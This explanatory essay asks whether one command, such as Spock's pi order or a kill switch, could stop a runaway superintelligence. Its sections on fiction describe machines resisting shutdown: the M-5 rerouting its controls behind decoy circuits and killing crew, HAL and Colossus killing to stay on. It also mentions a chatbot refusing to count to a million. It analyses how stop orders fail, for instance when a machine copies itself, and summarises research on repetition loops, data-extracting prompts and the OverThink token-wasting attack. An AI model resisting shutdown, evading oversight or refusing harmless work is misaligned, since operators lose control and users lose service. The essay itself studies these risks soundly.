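# The idea that one command could stop a runaway superintelligence

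## The story and what it takes for granted

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. One fear is that it might run away, meaning that it would keep doing something harmful and the people responsible for it could not regain control by ordinary means. A popular answer in television, jokes and, lately, politics is that one short instruction or quick action, such as saying the right words or pulling the plug, would stop it. A stop order is any single instruction or action meant to end a machine's dangerous activity at once. The best-known stop order in fiction is a demand for the last digit of pi.

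### The order to compute pi

"Wolf in the Fold", an episode of the American television series *Star Trek*, first aired on December 22, 1967. Its writer, Robert Bloch, also wrote the novel *Psycho*. The crew of the starship Enterprise investigates a string of murders on a peaceful planet and finds that the killer is Redjac, an ancient entity without a body. Redjac feeds on fear, moves from host to host, and was once known on Earth as Jack the Ripper. The crew corners its current host, an official named Hengist. Captain Kirk knocks him down, and the ship's doctor, McCoy, pronounces him dead. Laughter then comes over the loudspeakers because Redjac has moved into the ship's computer, which controls the ship, including life support.

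Spock, the science officer, tries to regain control and fails. He then announces a "Class A compulsory directive" and tells the computer, "Compute to the last digit the value of pi," as quoted in *Wolf in the Fold*, a recap in the online science-fiction magazine Reactor. Pi has no last digit because its decimals never end. Redjac shouts "No" over and over. Spock explains that the computer will work on the problem "to the exclusion of all else until we order it to stop." This leaves no room for Redjac, so it gets out of the computer.

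Redjac gets out alive, though. It first takes over Jaris, the planet's prefect, whom Spock knocks unconscious with a nerve pinch. Then it returns to Hengist's body and takes a junior officer hostage. The crew overpowers Hengist, injects him with a tranquilliser, takes him to the transporter (which beams people from place to place) and scatters him across deep space. Even then, Spock expects Redjac's consciousness to last for some time as billions of separate bits of energy.

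The tranquilliser matters more than most people remember. Kirk has McCoy drug nearly the whole crew so that Redjac will find no fear to feed on. The recaps differ on the sequence. In the one that quotes Spock's order, the sedative goes round the bridge first. Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015) puts the pi order first, has the nurse arrive while Redjac is still making threats, and credits both measures with giving the crew breathing space. The official synopsis, which the fan site TrekCore reproduces, leaves out pi and has the tranquillisers alone force the entity back into Hengist. That probably understates the role of Spock's order, which gave the crew a few minutes, but it shows that the plot can be summarised without the line everybody quotes.

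Later retellings tend to credit the command with the whole victory. MathWorld's *Pi Digits*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, correctly describes the command as forcing the entity out of the computer and sending the computer into an infinite loop. In *Pi Day 2018*, a short piece for March 14 (3.14 in American notation), Britt (2018) has Spock using pi to "kill a demonic computer". In The Forward's *The Secret Jewish History of Pi*, another Pi Day article, the enemy is a "murderous cyborg" that self-destructs. The episode contains no cyborg, nothing in it self-destructs, and the computer survives in working order. The Britt and Forward articles both leave out everything the crew had to do afterwards.

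### Three forms of the story

The order to compute pi gives the machine a task it can never finish. The machine keeps running, but the theory is that it will be too busy to do harm. Oddly, Spock adds that the computer is to go on calculating until the crew orders it to stop. His plan therefore assumes that the machine obeys orders, including a second, ordinary one given later.

In other stories a paradox or an argument breaks the machine. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, Kirk talks an artificial mind into destroying itself or breaking down in at least four episodes. In one of them, the android Norman seizes up when a man tells him "I am lying". The encyclopedia lists the pi order separately, under "related cases", which makes sense because an endless calculation contains no contradiction and the computer never fails at it. The self-destructing cyborg in the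 Pi Day article seems to combine Spock's endless task with one of Kirk's arguments.

The plain stop order is the word "stop", a plug or a switch, with no trick involved. The pi order appears in fiction, jokes and Pi Day articles, whereas people who seriously want a way to halt a dangerous AI propose the plain form. Their usual term in 2026 is "kill switch", which in public debate covers any mechanism for shutting down an AI system quickly in an emergency. It would be unfair to dismiss their proposals by pointing to Spock, because whether the pi order would work has little bearing on whether a switch in a data centre would, and vice versa.

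### Instructions and goals

All these stories gloss over the difference between an instruction and a goal. An instruction is something a system receives, such as a line of text, a spoken order or a signal from a button. A final goal is what the system pursues for its own sake. A taxi driver who hears "turn left here" turns left because he wants a fare and a satisfied passenger. A driver fleeing the police might hear the same words just as clearly and go straight on, because he wants to escape.

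Machines can differ in the same way. A pocket calculator has no goals, and the next key someone presses determines what it does. If a system's one final goal is to do what its operators want, the word "stop" is close to decisive, because it is excellent evidence of what they want. If the system has some other final goal, the same word is evidence that the operators are about to get in its way. The word alone then doesn't determine whether the system halts, though it might still do so because halting happens to serve its goal or because its designers managed to give such orders a special standing.

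"Wolf in the Fold" avoids this difficulty by splitting the enemy into the ship's computer, which follows instructions and has no goals of its own, and Redjac, which has the goal of feeding on fear and is never given an order. The computer obeys Spock's command, but Redjac leaves with its goal unchanged, which is why it soon takes a hostage.

In a runaway superintelligence, the system that received the order would also be the system with the unwelcome goal. Spock would have no obedient ship's computer underneath it to address. The only separate layer would be the hardware. Any such system would have to run on chips, cables and a power supply, which have no goals, and a plug or a switch acts on them directly. That seems to be the best reason for taking the plug more seriously than the pi order, and it holds only as long as people keep control of the hardware.

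### The five conditions

Whatever its form, a stop order works only if five things are true.

1. Someone knows in time that the machine has to stop, and is willing to give the order. A lifeguard who is looking the other way, or who shrinks from clearing a crowded pool, saves nobody.
2. The order reaches every part of the machine. A head teacher who closes the school over the loudspeaker has not told the class that is away on a trip.
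3. The machine puts the order above its current activity. A teenager deep in a video game hears the call to dinner and plays on.
4. The machine takes the order as the speaker meant it. Two children who hear "stop that" while they fight over a toy may stop shouting and go on pulling.
5. Carrying out the order ends the danger. Switching off the engine does not halt a car that is already rolling downhill.

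Any single failure would defeat the order, so modest doubts about each condition add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only about six times in ten (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59). These figures are illustrative, and assuming independence is probably too optimistic. A machine able to hide its actions might copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed, so the order would come too late and also miss some of the copies.

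Which conditions matter most depends on the form of the order. Pulling a plug cuts the power whether or not the machine understands or obeys, but it requires a single plug that someone can reach. A spoken "stop" works only if the machine listens and obeys. An argument works only if the machine can follow the reasoning and then breaks down over the conclusion, which is a strange combination. The endless task works only if the machine is obedient and takes instructions very literally.

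The episode assumes most of this. The Enterprise crew know something is wrong because Redjac laughs at them and threatens them over the loudspeakers. Until then, Redjac had killed for centuries on one planet after another without anyone identifying it, and three women die during the episode while suspicion rests on the ship's engineer. If it had kept quiet in the computer, the crew might have had no reason to give an order.

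The crew is also lucky that the Enterprise has a central computer that takes spoken orders, so one sentence in one room is enough to reach it. And Kirk can do without the computer for a while because, according to the recap that quotes Spock's order, the bridge crew has already switched everything to manual override. If the ship needed the computer to keep its air breathable, an order to work on pi "to the exclusion of all else" would threaten everyone aboard, and a captain might well hesitate to give it.

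The story's weak point is its assumption that the computer will obey, and fans have noticed. In *The Enterprise is haunted by the spirit of Jack the Ripper* (2025), the Musings of Middle-Aged Geek reviewer recalls wondering, as a child and again as an adult, how Spock could give a compulsory directive to a computer under Redjac's control. Britt's answer is that the spirit, once inside, still has to conform to the computer's rules, and Spock uses this loophole. That fits the scene well enough, but it doesn't explain why an entity that has just defeated Spock's other attempts to regain control would leave this channel open. The script's only explanation is that the directive is "compulsory", and everything else in the scene depends on that.

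Spock needs a computer whose understanding is oddly limited. A human mathematician who heard the order would reply that pi has no last digit and ask what he really wanted. The computer takes the order literally and starts work, which happens to be useful here. But someone who says "stop" in an emergency is usually relying on the machine to understand the purpose of the command and not find some narrow way to satisfy it.

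In "Wolf in the Fold", the computer does exactly what Spock tells it to do, but the danger continues because the killer, Redjac, escapes into another body. Even scattering Redjac in deep space may not have killed it. According to Memory Alpha, the hope was that it would die there from lack of nourishment. Later comic books, which are not part of the official story, brought it back. In one, it survives by latching on to a nearby starship. In another, it spends twenty years on a primitive planet, where it sets itself up as a god and casts Kirk as the devil.

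## Machines defeated by words in fiction

People told stories about halting an artificial servant with the right words long before computers or *Star Trek* existed. In the old stories, the words work by magic. Once the servant became a machine, writers needed another reason for it to stop, and they based each one on a different guess about what the machine is like.

### The clay man and the broom

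In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life to do his chores. In a short version published in 1808 by Jacob Grimm, the collector of fairy tales, the maker writes the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") on the golem's forehead. The golem grows a little every day, and when it gets alarmingly big, the maker rubs out the first letter. That leaves *met* ("dead"), and the golem collapses back into clay.

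Rubbing out a letter on a golem's forehead is more like pulling a plug than giving an order, because someone has to be able to reach it. Grimm tells of a man who let his golem grow too tall for that. He told it to pull off his boots and wiped away the letter when it bent down. This stopped the golem, but the falling clay killed him. His plan depended on the golem still obeying household orders and suspecting nothing.

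In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice whose master has gone out uses a spell to make a broom fetch water for a bath. When the tub is full, he realizes he has forgotten the word that ends the spell. He shouts at the broom to stop, but it keeps fetching water. He splits it with an axe, and both halves get up and fetch water. The master comes home and sends them back to their corner with a single command.

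The apprentice in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" notices the danger early and badly wants to stop the broom, but it responds to only one formula, so a clear "stop" has no effect. Splitting it with an axe, the closest thing in the poem to pulling a plug, makes two brooms and doubles the flood. Luckily, the master returns before the house is ruined, and his words work on both brooms at once. People usually remember the poem, fairly, as a warning against starting what you can't stop, though the ending is rather comforting because an expert exists who knows the word.

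### Dilemmas for robots

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941), an argument, rather than a magic word, defeats the machine. *Monkey Wrench*, a review on Schlock Value, a blog about old science fiction, calls the story the earliest example of this plot device that the reviewer could find, though he hasn't seen anyone confirm that it came first.

Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Herbie, a robot who can read minds because of a manufacturing accident, counts hurt feelings as injury, so he tells people what they want to hear. He tells Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, that a colleague loves her, and she later finds out that this is false. Two senior colleagues then want Herbie to solve a problem they have failed to solve. Giving them the answer would humiliate them, and withholding it would disappoint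 them. In revenge for the lie, Calvin repeats both halves of this dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses for good.

Herbie breaks because his law is absolute and he has no way to choose the lesser harm. A nurse who has to give a child a painful injection faces the same kind of conflict and gives the injection anyway. Asimov also makes Calvin's job very easy. Herbie is a single robot in a single room, he listens, and the rule she invokes already overrides everything else he does. He has been lying out of misplaced kindness, not running out of control, and an ordinary instruction to keep quiet might well have been enough.

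Gordon Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench" (1951) uses a paradox instead of a dilemma. Cary Harmon, a lawyer, visits Burke McIntyre at a weather station on Venus run by a computer called the Brain. When Burke boasts that nothing can break the computer, Cary bets that he can. He tells the Brain that it must reject what he is now saying, because "all the statements I make are incorrect." The Brain locks up trying to deal with this, and Cary wins the bet.

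The Brain could have escaped the paradox by treating Cary's claim as false. That would imply only that Cary has made at least one correct statement in his life, which is not a contradiction. A stricter version is "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. But even a genuine paradox would lock up only a machine that must finish every problem it is given before it can do anything else. Schlock Value's reviewer complains that nobody in the story can restart the Brain or tell it to drop the question.

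Dickson saw that the machine might be doing useful work, which later writers tended to forget. Cary's order stops every part of the machine, including the circuits that keep the station habitable. There was no danger before he spoke, but with a blizzard outside, the two men will now probably die.

### Captain Kirk's arguments

Kirk's four best-known victories over machines come from episodes that aired between February 1967 and March 1968. Only one really involves a computer blowing up over a paradox, though people often describe all four that way.

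In "The Return of the Archons", a computer called Landru has governed a planet for some 6,000 years. It keeps the population, which it calls the Body, peaceful by controlling their minds. Reactor's *The Return of the Archons* recounts how Kirk and Spock blast through a wall to reach the computer and argue with it. Landru exists for the good of the Body, but it admits that it reserves creativity to itself. Spock replies that without creativity the Body dies. Kirk calls the computer evil, and it destroys itself.

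The argument makes some sense, because a ruler who cares about his people should want to know that he is harming them. Landru's response is harder to believe. It accepts the point from two armed intruders it has just described as a poison, lets them decide what is good for the Body, and then destroys itself without first considering whether it could loosen its control. A commenter on the Reactor recap compared Kirk to a computer virus, since the machines he meets will accept data from almost anyone.

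In "The Changeling", which aired that September, the machine applies its own rule to itself. Nomad is an old Earth space probe that merged with an alien device for sterilising soil samples. It now kills any life it judges imperfect and has wiped out the four billion inhabitants of one star system. It spares the Enterprise because it mistakes Kirk for its dead creator, Jackson Roykirk, and it obeys his ordinary orders as long as the mistake lasts. When Nomad "improves" the engines so much that the ship may tear itself apart, Kirk tells it to undo the changes, and it does. Then he loses his temper over two dead guards and lets slip that he is also one of the biological units it despises. Nomad thinks this over, stops obeying him and shuts off life support.

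In the dialogue in Reactor's *The Changeling*, Kirk escapes by first having Nomad confirm that everything in error must be sterilised, with no exceptions. He then tells it that it has made three errors: it mistook him for Roykirk, failed to notice the mistake, and failed to correct it by sterilisation. He shouts, "Execute your prime function!"

This is the cleverest of the arguments because Kirk tells Nomad to carry on with its work against a new target instead of asking it to stop, so he doesn't need it to rank his wishes above its mission. He does need it to believe him, and I can find nothing in the plot to explain why it would. Keith R.A. DeCandido, who reviewed the episode for Reactor in 2015, asks why Nomad would take Kirk's word after deciding that he was flawed and not worth obeying. Torie Atkinson, in the site's earlier review, wonders why it doesn't conclude that Kirk, being imperfect,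 is the one in error.

Nomad is still dangerous after Kirk's argument convinces it, and the crew barely manages to beam it into space before it blows itself up. In an early draft, Kirk fed it all the literature in the ship's computer, and the illogic made it destroy itself. The broadcast version is better because the argument depends on Nomad's purpose.

In the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd" (November 1967), a true paradox defeats the android Norman. He coordinates some 200,000 androids who plan to serve people until they become dependent and lose control of their own lives. Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) describes how the crew first disables several androids with nonsense. Spock tells one android that he loves her, then tells her identical twin that he hates her because the two are identical. The crew then acts out an explosion for Norman, and the swindler Harry Mudd admits that he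 lied about it. Kirk says that everything Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd says, "I am lying." Norman tries to work it out, begs for an explanation, and shuts down with smoke coming from his head.

Mudd's sentence can't consistently be true or false. If it is true, he is lying, so it is false, and if it is false, he isn't lying, so it is true. It also contains no command. Philosophers have puzzled over it since antiquity without harm. It stops Norman only because he, like the Brain on Venus and the ship's computer in "Wolf in the Fold", can't put a problem aside. The crew don't have to defeat the other 200,000 androids separately, since they all depend on Norman.

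### The M-5 and the switch that failed

The M-5, in "The Ultimate Computer" (March 1968), is the most useful case, because the crew tries the sensible things first. The M-5 is an experimental computer that runs the Enterprise during a war game. When it destroys a harmless freighter, Kirk tries to switch it off, and a force field throws him across the room. According to Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer*, the engineers then try to unplug it. The M-5 vaporises a crewman and starts drawing power directly from the ship's engines. Spock and the chief engineer try to cut it off from navigation, but it has already rerouted its controls and left the old circuits looking active as a decoy. It then attacks four other ships and kills hundreds of people.

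No one tries to reason with the M-5 until then. Its creator, Dr Daystrom, tries first and has a breakdown. Kirk then asks the M-5 why it must survive, and it replies that it must protect people. When he asks whether it must survive by murder, it says it cannot murder because that is against the laws of man and God. Kirk points to the dead aboard one of the ships, the Excalibur, and the M-5 accepts that the penalty for murder is death and shuts itself down.

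Kirk uses a moral argument, not a paradox, and it works because Daystrom modelled the M-5 on his own mind, including his ethical convictions. *Star Trek*'s writers gave Kirk an opponent that already believes murder is wrong but hasn't noticed that it has committed any, so one correction is enough. An M-5 that didn't care about murder could have agreed with every word and kept firing. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay on the computers in the series, blames any pathological behaviour they show on their human makers and takes the M-5 as a clear example. By the same reasoning, Daystrom deserves some of the credit for the shutdown, because he gave the M-5 the convictions Kirk appealed to.

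The command comes too late to prevent the attack on the fleet, though, and Atkinson asks why nobody thought of talking to the M-5 sooner. The shutdown also leaves the Enterprise drifting in front of ships that now have permission to destroy it. Kirk keeps the shields down and gambles that Commodore Wesley, who commands the attackers, will hold his fire. Wesley does, but if he had fired, the stop order would have got everyone aboard killed.

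CounterPunch's *Star Trek's "The Ultimate Computer" and Today's Fears About AI* recommends the episode to Elon Musk as support for his worries about AI without "an OFF switch". This is an odd lesson to draw from the episode, because the first thing that fails in it is an attempt to switch the machine off.

### How many machines did Kirk talk to death?

Counts of the machines Kirk defeats with words range from four to seven, mostly because people are counting different things. Memory Alpha counts four (Landru, Nomad, Norman and the M-5), all of which Kirk confronts with a contradiction or dilemma. Its list of cases also includes Rayna, an android who dies when she has to choose between her love for Kirk and her love for the man who made her. She is presumably left out of the count because nobody defeats her with an argument.

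The *Star Trek* historian Marc Cushman, quoted in CounterPunch, also counts four mechanical minds that Kirk short-circuited with logic, and calls the M-5 the "fourth and final" one. But he puts Landru among the computers on which Kirk "pulled the plug", so his list of four may be different.

Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *Star Trek* counts six artificial minds that Kirk destroyed by any means. Its list adds Rayna, with the caveat that she may be an exception, and Vaal, a machine that a planet's inhabitants worship as a god. Vaal doesn't belong on a list of verbal victories, because Kirk has the inhabitants stop feeding it while the Enterprise fires on it from orbit.

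Schlock Value's reviewer gives the highest figure, seven, or 9% of Kirk's episodes by his calculation, but he doesn't list them. One way to reach seven is to add Andrea, an android who behaves erratically after Kirk kisses her. Reactor's reviewers count her episode as one of three times before "I, Mudd" that Kirk outthought a computer "or something like it".

In Star Trek, Captain Kirk stops about four machines with words alone. Only one of them fails because of a logical paradox, and Mudd helps him defeat it.

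### Machines that won't be talked down

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968, less than a month after the M-5 episode aired. HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery, reads the lips of two astronauts and learns that they may disconnect it. It kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation, and locks the other, Dave Bowman, outside. Bowman orders it to open the doors. HAL understands the order but refuses because it considers the mission too important for Bowman to jeopardise.

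Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL by hand, pulling out its memory units. HAL, now relying on words, apologises, reassures him and pleads with him to stop, but he keeps working. The task is hard, but it is possible because all of HAL's higher functions sit in one room that Bowman can enter and HAL can't defend. Pulling out the units would not have stopped HAL if it had been able to run on a second computer somewhere else.

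In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer control of the country's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no one can interfere with it. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it and starts giving orders. When the two governments cut the link between the machines, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Two programmers try to overload Colossus, which is about as close as serious film gets to the pi order. Colossus notices, has them executed and is still in charge when the film ends.

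The builders of Colossus had already given up most of what a stop order needs by putting the hardware out of reach and letting the machine punish anyone who tried to use the access that remained. Everybody knows the machine has to stop, but the people who could give the order have to weigh it against the loss of a city.

In the *Doctor Who* story "The Green Death" (1973), the Doctor tries the liar paradox on BOSS, a computer that claims to be infallible. BOSS pretends to struggle with the paradox, but it has called security. Kirk never has to consider that a machine clever enough to follow his argument may also be able to work out what he hopes will happen.

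In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager named David Lightman breaks into an American military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing and searches for the codes that would launch real missiles. A general wants to unplug it, but an adviser explains that shutting it down would signal to the missile silos that headquarters had been destroyed, and they would launch.

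David gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself. If both sides play competently, that game always ends in a draw. After a long run of draws, the computer tries out its strategies for nuclear war, finds that none of them produces a winner, and gives up the game.

David's words matter because they set the computer a task, and it stops because of what it learns from that task. The computer's goal is to win, so learning that nobody can win removes its reason to play. The same lesson would have made no difference if its final goal had been to launch the missiles. The script also helps David by having the computer draw the right conclusion about nuclear war from tic-tac-toe, before it launches anything.

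### The worn-out trick

The device was partly a joke from early on. The robot in the American sitcom *My Living Doll* was saying "does not compute" in 1964, before Kirk had confronted any machines. "I, Mudd" is itself a comedy, and Reactor's reviewers marked it down for repeating earlier episodes. Schlock Value's reviewer calls the trick "a joke now," but thinks readers probably found it clever when "The Monkey Wrench" ended with it in 1951.

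Defeating a machine with words has long been an affectionate joke. Rowland (2012), in *Kirk Your Enthusiasm (5)*, celebrates Kirk as the greatest "Computer Admonisher" and suggests that we may all have to admonish a phone or a toaster one day. Rowland also reports doubting his own worth because of Kirk's speech to Nomad, until he remembered that he was not a perfect exterminating machine.

Other comedies vary the trick. In an episode of *Red Dwarf*, the android Kryten tells a more powerful android that there is no heaven for machines. The other android can't cope with this and shuts down, but Kryten keeps working because he believes he was lying. In *Futurama*, a paradox has no effect on a murderous robot Santa Claus because he has "paradox-absorbing crumple zones". In *The Simpsons*, a robot that corrects people's grammar explodes after listening to gangsters talk.

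A poster made for the video game *Portal 2* (2011) advises staff who meet a rogue AI to stand still, remain calm and scream a paradox at it. In the game, GLaDOS, a brilliant computer, tries this on her rival Wheatley by telling him "This sentence is false." She has to avoid thinking about the sentence herself. Wheatley, who isn't very bright, answers "true" and is unaffected.

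## What the pi order would do to a real computer

A real computer would survive the order to compute pi. It could answer immediately, or it could work on pi indefinitely while its other programs ran as before. *Star Trek Computing* (2015), a post on the theory-of-computation blog Computational Complexity, cites Spock's order as an example of how badly the series got computers wrong, but doesn't explain the mistake.

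### A digit that doesn't exist

Pi is irrational, which means that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it exactly. Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* recounts that Johann Lambert proved this in 1761. Pi therefore has no last digit. If its decimals stopped after five places, pi would equal the fraction 314,159/100,000, and the same reasoning rules out stopping after five trillion.

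Spock's explanation is that pi is transcendental, which is true, but the trick only needs a number whose decimals never end. A transcendental number solves no equation made up of whole-number multiples of powers of x. The square root of 2 isn't transcendental, because it solves x² − 2 = 0, but its decimals never end either. The number doesn't even have to be irrational, since one third is a fraction and 0.333... has no last digit.

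A program that has stored the fact that pi has no last digit can say so at once and go back to what it was doing. Spock's plan works only if the computer can calculate pi to any length but cannot use the theorem that pi is irrational, which was already two centuries old in 1967.

Unlimited speed wouldn't help a computer find the last digit of pi. The magazine Strange Horizons describes an imaginary "Zeno machine" that takes a minute over its first step and then halves the time for each later step, so it finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could work out every digit of pi, but it couldn't find the last one because there isn't one.

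### Computing pi anyway

A computer that took the order literally could calculate pi as record attempts do, using the Chudnovsky formula, an endless sum in which each term adds about 14 correct digits. The program uses binary splitting rather than adding the terms one at a time. Yee and Kondo describe this in *10 Trillion Digits of Pi* as a divide-and-conquer method. It cuts the sum in half, cuts the halves in half, and combines the pieces into enormous whole numbers. A long division and a square root at the end turn these into pi.

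This method requires a target number of digits at the start, and "to the last digit" doesn't specify one. A program following the order literally would probably have to set a target, reach it, then set a larger one, and so on.

The work of computing n digits of pi grows roughly as n(log n)³, according to the mathematics site The Aperiodical. Computing ten billion digits should therefore take 13.7 times as long as computing one billion. *y-cruncher*, the web page for Yee's pi program of the same name, lists times of 219 seconds and 17 seconds on one desktop processor, a factor of 13. The time per digit thus rises as the calculation goes on, but only slowly.

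The storage needed for pi grows in proportion to the number of digits. A decimal digit carries about 3.32 bits of information, and a byte is 8 bits, so n digits take about 0.415n bytes. *Google Cloud Topples the Pi Record* (Yee, 2019) announced a record of 31.4 trillion decimal digits, or 26.1 trillion digits in base 16. Each base-16 digit takes half a byte, so the result takes about 13 trillion bytes, which is again 0.415 bytes per decimal digit.

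The current record for calculating pi is 314 trillion digits. The technology publication StorageReview set it on a single server with 384 processor cores, in a 110-day run from July 31 to November 18, 2025. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirmed it in June 2026. The digits would fit into about 130 terabytes, but the calculation needed up to 1,600 terabytes of working space. The run used 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which StorageReview prices at $517.

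On most machines, then, the calculation would stop when the disk filled up. *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, Yee and Kondo's account of their 2013 record, is subtitled "And we're out of disk space..." Their run took 94 days and used about 66 terabytes of disk to produce a result that fits into 5 terabytes.

A program can avoid this by throwing digits away. *Cook's Class Contains Pi* (2009) describes an algorithm that David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe discovered in 1995. It finds any binary digit of pi without working out the earlier ones, so it needs very little memory. A computer could use it to keep producing digits until the hardware wore out, though each one would take longer than the last.

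A computer that interpreted Spock's order as a request for as many digits of pi as possible might reasonably wait before starting. Yee estimates, crudely by his own account, that once a pi calculation would take more than two or three years, waiting for faster hardware gets the result sooner.

### Why the other work goes on

None of this would stop the computer from doing other things. Modern computers divide their time between programs. A hardware timer interrupts the running program many times a second, and the operating system then decides which program runs next. This works even if the running program would never finish.

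A pi calculation that is one of 100 equal tasks sharing a processor gets 1% of its time and slows the other 99 by about 1%. At that rate the record run would have taken 30 years instead of 110 days, but the delay would hardly matter to anyone using the machine for something else. On a cluster of 10,000 processors, a pi calculation running on one of them uses 0.01% of the total. A superintelligence would presumably run on far more hardware than that, and could obey Spock's order in full using a small fraction of it.

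Operators can shrink the share further by giving a task such low priority that it runs only when nothing else needs the processor. They can also set a time limit, after which the operating system ends the task. Endless loops are a common programming mistake, and shared computers regularly have to deal with them. Even StorageReview, which wanted the digits as fast as possible, kept 4 of its 384 cores free for the system's background work.

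Spock's order would get round time-sharing only because it demands that the computer drop everything else. Given that demand, counting upwards from one would work just as well as computing pi.

The scene was less far-fetched when it first aired in 1967. Many computers still ran one job at a time, and a job that never finished held up everyone else's until an operator cancelled it. But time-sharing already existed, and a starship that ran its doors, engines and air from one computer would need it.

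To stop every other program from running on a modern system, the pi calculation would need absolute priority on every processor. But anyone who can enforce that priority can also suspend the other programs directly, which would make the calculation unnecessary. It could help only if someone had lost the ability to stop programs but could still give one priority over all the others, which is more or less what viewers have to believe for the script to work.

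A better defence of Spock is that people with no authority over a computer can sometimes overload it. In a denial-of-service attack, outsiders send a system so much work that it can't serve its normal users. The attack can succeed if the machine accepts too many requests or spends too long on each one, even if it doesn't rank them above everything else.

### Programs that might never end

Spock might instead look for an endless task that the computer couldn't recognise as endless. Such tasks exist, because Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually end. Computer scientists call this the halting problem.

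The proof starts by assuming that some checker always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will end and ending if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

This rules out a method that works for every program, but many particular cases are still easy. A program that prints ten numbers ends. A program that looks for the last digit of pi never does, because Lambert's proof shows that pi has no last digit. It is harder to tell whether a program ends if it searches pi for a million sevens in a row and stops when it finds them. Most mathematicians would expect it to end, because the digits look thoroughly mixed, but nobody has proved that they are. Borwein's lecture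 slides, *Life of Pi*, give this open question about how the digits are distributed as one reason for studying pi.

Spock would gain little by choosing the harder search, because a computer can abandon a task without knowing whether it will end. The halting problem limits prediction, which is why it appears in arguments that nobody could guarantee to contain a superintelligence, but it doesn't prevent a computer from interrupting a program after an hour.

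The liar paradox is even less of a threat. A program can count the 23 characters in "This sentence is false.", store them or translate the sentence into French. Only a program that tries to assign the sentence a truth value and keeps revising its answer could run into trouble. A similar problem occurs in a spreadsheet when a user enters a formula that makes a cell the opposite of itself. The spreadsheet usually shows a warning about a circular reference, and the rest of the sheet still works.

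### Asking a language model for endless output

Most current fears about AI concern systems built around language models, which people do address in words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stops when it produces an "end" marker or reaches a limit its operator has set.

OpenAI's most capable released model can produce at most 128,000 tokens per response, at a price of $50 per million, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The longest possible answer to Spock would cost $6.40 and, even at three digits to a token, contain fewer than 400,000 digits of pi. Anthropic sets the same limit for its Claude Opus 5, or 300,000 tokens in a mode for bulk requests. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps and uses other software, could continue past these limits for as long as its budget allowed. But a sensible one would write a program to compute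 pi and leave it running in the background.

Often the model declines, even when the task is finite. In August 2025, videos of people asking ChatGPT to count aloud to one million spread widely, and one of them drew over 24 million views in four days, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Count To 1 Million*. ChatGPT objected that the count "would literally take days" in a clip described in Black Enterprise's *‘Don’t Be Difficult’ ChatGPT User Gets Into Argument With AI*. In an earlier attempt, from April 2024, ChatGPT stopped at 10,000 and skipped to the last few numbers.

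In late 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities reported a strange effect of one endless task. When they told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes stopped repeating it after a while and began to print passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. This was a privacy failure, but the service kept running throughout. OpenAI restricted such requests soon afterwards.

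Models can also get stuck repeating themselves without anyone asking them to. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. They gave open models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With the randomness in the models' word choice turned off, one small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose output it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to harder problems and 13% of its responses to easier ones.

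Part of their explanation is that repetition can be the safest guess. Suppose that in the training examples the next step is a useful one 70% of the time and a repeat of something already written 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right useful step from nine others, it gives each of the ten a 7% chance. Repetition keeps its 30%, which makes it the most likely choice. Once the model has repeated itself, another repeat becomes even more likely.

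Repetition loops are the nearest real-life equivalent to Norman's breakdown in "I, Mudd", and they still occur. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that open models can repeat a line until they reach their token limit, even while using other software. A new repetition penalty eliminated loops that ran to the limit in all five models tested. Even without the penalty, a loop ends when the model reaches its token limit.

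Questions that have no answer are a closer parallel to Spock's trick. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on the broken problems and 1,226 on the intact ones. It pointed out that something was missing from only about one in six of the broken problems. GPT-4o, an older kind of model that doesn't reason at length, wrote about 200 tokens either way and pointed out the gap in nearly half of the broken problems.

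So it can be easier to make a machine waste effort if it has learned to think hard, which supports Spock's tactic. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often suspected the problem early but kept going. But the models they tested are now well out of date, and the extra work was far from endless, mostly two to four times the usual amount.

### Costly inputs and a magic phrase

Deliberate attacks can waste much more. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tampered with outside material that reasoning models read to answer questions. The models used up to 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens on three sets of test questions, and agents that write software used up to 17 times as many. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a 46-fold increase would raise the cost of an answer that normally takes 1,000 reasoning tokens from 5 cents to $2.30.

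Kumar and colleagues designed the attack so that the models would still answer the original question correctly, because a wrong answer might reveal the attack. This would not help Spock, because a model that does 46 times as much thinking and then finishes its job is slower and more expensive but no less dangerous.

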